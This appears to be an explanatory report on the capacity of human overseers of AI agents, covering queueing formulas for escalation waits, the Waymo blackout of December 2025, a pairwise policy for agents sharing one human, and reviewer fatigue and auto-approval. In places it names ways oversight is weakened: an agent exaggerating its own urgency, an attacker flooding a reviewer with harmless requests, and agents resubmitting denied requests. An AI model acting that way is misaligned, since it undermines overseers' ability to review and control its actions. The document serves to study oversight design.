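| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes | 0.5 |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes | 3 |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes | 8 |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes | 18 |
| 19.5 | 97.5% | 117 minutes | 38 |

If λ is the number of questions per hour and μ is the number the overseer can answer, the average wait in hours is:

*W* = (λ/μ) / (μ − λ)

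The denominator is the overseer's spare capacity. Going from 16 to 19 questions an hour cuts that capacity from 4 questions an hour to 1, and the wait grows almost fivefold. At 20 questions an hour there is no spare capacity, and the queue grows without limit.

A queue forms even when the overseer is free for a fifth of the day, because free time in a quiet half-hour can't be used to answer questions that arrive in a busy one. The formula assumes that questions arrive at random and independently of each other, and that many answers take little time while a few take much longer. If every answer took exactly three minutes, the waits would halve, to 6 and 28.5 minutes. The formula also assumes that agents keep asking at the same rate while they wait. An agent that stops work until it gets an answer can't ask anything else, which shortens the queue, but only because less work gets done.

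Two overseers answer questions sooner from one shared queue than from separate ones, because neither sits idle while questions wait for the other. If each separately handles 16 questions an hour, the average wait is 12 minutes. If they share all 32, the average wait is about 5 minutes. Sharing works only for questions that either overseer can answer, which excludes many questions about what one particular person wants.

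### Will the answer come in time?

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) uses queueing theory to decide which actions an agent should hand to a human. SARC is a design for software that checks an agent's actions against rules before, during and after they run. Some rules block an action outright, while others escalate it to a human, who has to decide. For each escalation rule, the designer states how long someone has to undo the action before losses grow. If the expected wait for a human is longer than that, the oversight comes too late to be effective.

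In one of Besanson's examples, a purchasing agent needs a manager's approval for any order of €50,000 or more. If no manager responds within 10 minutes, the software denies the order. Approving it by default would weaken oversight, because more orders would go through without review as managers got busier.

When the expected wait is too long, Besanson suggests adding staff, blocking that kind of action, or escalating it earlier. Escalating earlier can backfire because a stricter rule also sends more requests to the queue. Wang and colleagues report that OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staffing is tight.

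An agent that knows the rules can also avoid proposing actions that need approval. Besanson argues that halving the number of requests this way would help an overloaded team more than hiring would, which is true of a large team, where one more person makes little difference. But hiring helps more when a lone overseer gets 19 requests an hour. Adding a second overseer cuts the average wait from 57 minutes to about 1, while halving the requests cuts it to about 3.

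Comparing the average wait with the time limit is also too lenient a test. At 15 requests an hour, the average wait is 9 minutes, within the 10-minute limit, but a third of requests would wait longer than 10 minutes. A designer should therefore check what share of answers would come too late.

Automatically denying late requests keeps the queue under control, because the overseer spends no time on requests that lapse. If requests lapse after ten minutes in the queue, about 11% lapse unread when 15 arrive an hour. At 25 an hour, which is more than the overseer can handle, the queue stays short, but about 28% lapse. This assumes that agents accept the denial. If they send the same request again, the queue fills up with repeats.

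### When every agent asks at once

Averages are even less useful when a single event makes many agents send the overseer questions at once. Agents that rely on the same software or records tend to get stuck at the same time, so their questions are not independent.

Suppose an overseer receives 16 questions each hour and takes exactly three minutes to answer each one. If the questions are evenly spaced, none of them has to wait. If they all arrive on the hour, the hourly rate is the same, but they wait 22.5 minutes on average and the last one waits 45.

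Recovery from a surge can take far longer than the surge. Suppose an outage adds 100 questions at once, and the overseer can answer 20 an hour. If no other questions arrived, clearing the extra ones would take five hours. But if 16 ordinary questions also arrive each hour, the overseer has time for only four of the extra ones, so clearing them takes about 25 hours. At 19 ordinary questions an hour, it takes 100 hours.

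During the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sent requests for confirmation to remote assistants when they reached dark traffic signals. The connection was fast. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. But in February 2026 the company had only about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles. They respond only when a car requests help, and do not watch the cars continuously.

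In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) describes how the queue built up. Some traffic lights were out by noon, and for several hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and some may have been due to ordinary traffic. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it.

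The people trying to get the cars moved then faced a second queue, on Waymo's hotline for first responders. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent more than two and a half hours on them, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The head of the city's emergency department told a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco that the mayor contacted Waymo's executives directly and got through almost immediately.

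SFMTA lists three cases in which a Waymo car interfered with the fire department:

- Firefighters arriving at the burning substation that had caused the power cut had to move a car so that other crews could get in.
- A stalled car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A car blocked a fire crew on its way to another fire. A dispatcher called at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

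Stationary cars also blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The city cautions that its staff did not keep these records to measure the effects of driverless cars, and that those effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut. It also believes the records miss many incidents because its staff were busy with the emergency.

Delays in a queue like this can generate more requests. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, and suggests that poor sorting and assignment of requests could have made the delays keep growing. This was speculation, but simple arithmetic shows how it could happen. If one question in five, including follow-ups, leads to another, 16 questions an hour become 20, and an overseer who can answer 20 an hour has no spare capacity.

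Nobody outside the company can check how overloaded the assistants were. None of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often their remote assistants step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). At the city's hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it has per car, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

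Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff of a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, so they can respond sooner. It has also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system to sort problems by priority. Most importantly, it can now mark a whole region as having a blackout. A Waymo director said that cars in such a region then do not need to send requests about dark signals, according to Frances Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

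With that last change, the whole fleet gets one answer instead of a separate answer for each car, much as one rule about payroll exports could cover 40 of the records agent's folders. This is probably the best remedy for questions with a common cause, because extra staff would have been idle on most other days. But a mistake in a message to the fleet affects every car that receives it, so such a message deserves more careful review than an answer to one car.

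### Which question should come first?

Smith also notes that clearing a jam may require freeing particular cars before others. Similarly, an answer can matter more to the other agents in the queue than to the agent that asked. Wang and colleagues study this problem by extending their single-agent model, in which the agent can search, ask or work. In the extended model, several agents share one human, who can answer at most one question per period.

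If only the human can supply the missing facts and the agents have nothing else to do, the human should answer the most urgent question first. The best order is less obvious when agents may find some answers themselves. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the human is always available, and one search will settle whether an answer is on file:

| Agent | Penalty for each period of delay | Chance that the answer is on file |
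|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The expected total cost depends on which question the human answers first:

| Agents waiting | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 | |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 | 7.86 |

With only A and B waiting, the human should answer A, the most urgent. Agent B will probably fail to find its own answer in the meantime, but it loses little by waiting another period. When C joins the queue, the human should answer B first, because A will probably find its own answer, leaving the human free to help C next. If the human answered A first, both B and C would probably still need help.

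A and B are the same in both cases, so no score based on each task alone can give the right order in both. Wang and colleagues prove this for any such score, including one based on urgency or on the chance of finding the answer. Finding the best plan for all the tasks together is feasible for three or four tasks, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of tasks.

Their solution, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, looks at tasks two at a time. It first calculates the lowest expected cost of each task if it had a human to itself. For each pair, it then calculates how much more the two would cost if they shared one human:

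Δ*ᵢⱼ* = *V*ᵢⱼ − *V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ

Here *V*ᵢ and *V*ⱼ are the costs of the two tasks alone, and *V*ᵢⱼ is their combined cost when they share an overseer. For example, suppose the human is available half the time, and two agents with delay penalties of 4 and 1 per period can do nothing until they get an answer. The human answers the more urgent one first, so the other waits two extra periods on average. At a penalty of 1 per period, the price of sharing is 2.

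The policy estimates the cost of all the tasks by adding each task's individual cost and a term for each pair of tasks. In each period, it picks the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost. The policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack an answer. If no search can succeed, its cost is at most twice the optimum.

Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each. On average its cost was 0.07% above the optimum, and in the worst case 1.87%. It also beat three simple rules:

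| Rule | Average saving from the pairwise policy |
|---|---|
| Never search, and ask the most urgent question first | 18% |
| Search once, then ask if that fails | 29% |
| Never search, and ask in random order | 31% |

Most of that saving comes from deciding well whether each agent should search or ask, rather than from coordinating the agents. A policy that decided well for each task but ignored the queue was only 1.2% above the optimum on average, though it was 21% above in the worst case. Coordination helps more as the number of tasks grows. Compared with the policy that ignores the queue, the pairwise policy saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

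The policy needs estimates of how often the human is available and how likely each search is to succeed. It usually tolerates errors in these estimates, but when Wang and colleagues gave it too low an estimate of the human's availability, it did slightly worse on average than the policy that ignores the queue.

They also ran a case study in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did the purchasing tasks that lacked a delivery deadline, four at a time. A search returned six documents, which included outdated drafts and requirements for other purchases and might or might not include the deadline. A script played the human and always gave the right answer.

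The agents made all 640 purchases correctly and never mistook a decoy for the real deadline, so the policies differed only in how well they used time and attention. When searching was expensive, coordination made no difference if the human was always available. If the human was available a quarter of the time, the pairwise policy saved an average of 11% compared with the policy that ignored the queue. Each setting had only ten sets of tasks and the results varied widely, but the model predicts a similar saving of 9%.

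The saving came from searches that no agent would make for its own benefit. Each search carried a penalty of 1.5 and had a 24% chance of success. For an agent with nothing else to do, a success saved an average of four periods of waiting and 0.5 for the human's time, so a search was worth about 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.1. If another agent was next in the queue, a success also saved that agent four periods, so the search was worth about 2. The agents therefore searched 3.6 times per set of tasks and asked three questions under the pairwise policy, compared with no searches and four questions under the other policy.

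The controller needs a number for how urgent each task is. The overseer should set it, because an agent that could choose its own would finish sooner by exaggerating. Unlike the overseer in the model, real overseers often answer several questions in a row and then leave.

### Attention that wears out

All these calculations assume that the overseer's hundredth answer is as good as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates what happens if it is not. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting files or deploying software. Most are deliberately hard to judge, and Turan labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A language model and a set of fixed rules give each action a risk score, and the system escalates every action that scores above a chosen threshold.

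The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. For example, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

A dangerous action can get through because the system never escalates it, or because a tired reviewer approves it. Escalating more actions reduces the first kind of mistake and increases the second.

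| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at the best share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything therefore let more danger through than escalating 64% to 72% of the actions. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real people, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from that assumption. The percentages also depend on a difficult set of actions and a weak scoring system, which had to escalate nearly all the safe actions to avoid missing any dangerous ones.

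The simulated reviewer also never rests. In the same model, three reviewers with a capacity of 50 each could split the 125 actions and catch everything, so the argument for escalating less depends on having too few reviewers. If there is only one, the system could show the riskiest actions first, while the reviewer is fresh. An attacker can also try to exploit fatigue by overloading a reviewer with harmless requests so that a harmful one gets less attention.

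Evidence from real reviewers supports this but does not supply the missing curve. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code changes written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths of their reviews. The rise tracked each reviewer's experience much more closely than the calendar date, and the code changes did not get smaller over time. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

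Higher approval rates don't prove that review got worse, however. Some reviewers may have learned that a particular agent's work was good, or become better at telling which changes needed attention. Approval also rose gradually as reviewers gained experience, so fatigue may not be the cause. A break can help a tired reviewer, but it may do little for one who has got used to clicking "approve".

Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about AI agents and found that the burden of reviewing actions was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, in some cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Turan's model leaves out this possibility, which is worse than fatigue because a reviewer who has switched off the prompts catches nothing. The reports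 do not show how common automatic approval is among all users.

In 31 reports, the prompt showed users the command the agent wanted to run but not what it would do to their files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but the script can contain anything. Asking less often would not have helped these users, because even a fresh reviewer cannot make a good decision without knowing what a command will do.

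A team can test its reviewers' limits by planting known errors early and late in a day's reviews and comparing how many the reviewers catch. If they catch far fewer late in the day, the team has reason to escalate fewer routine actions or share the reviews among more people.
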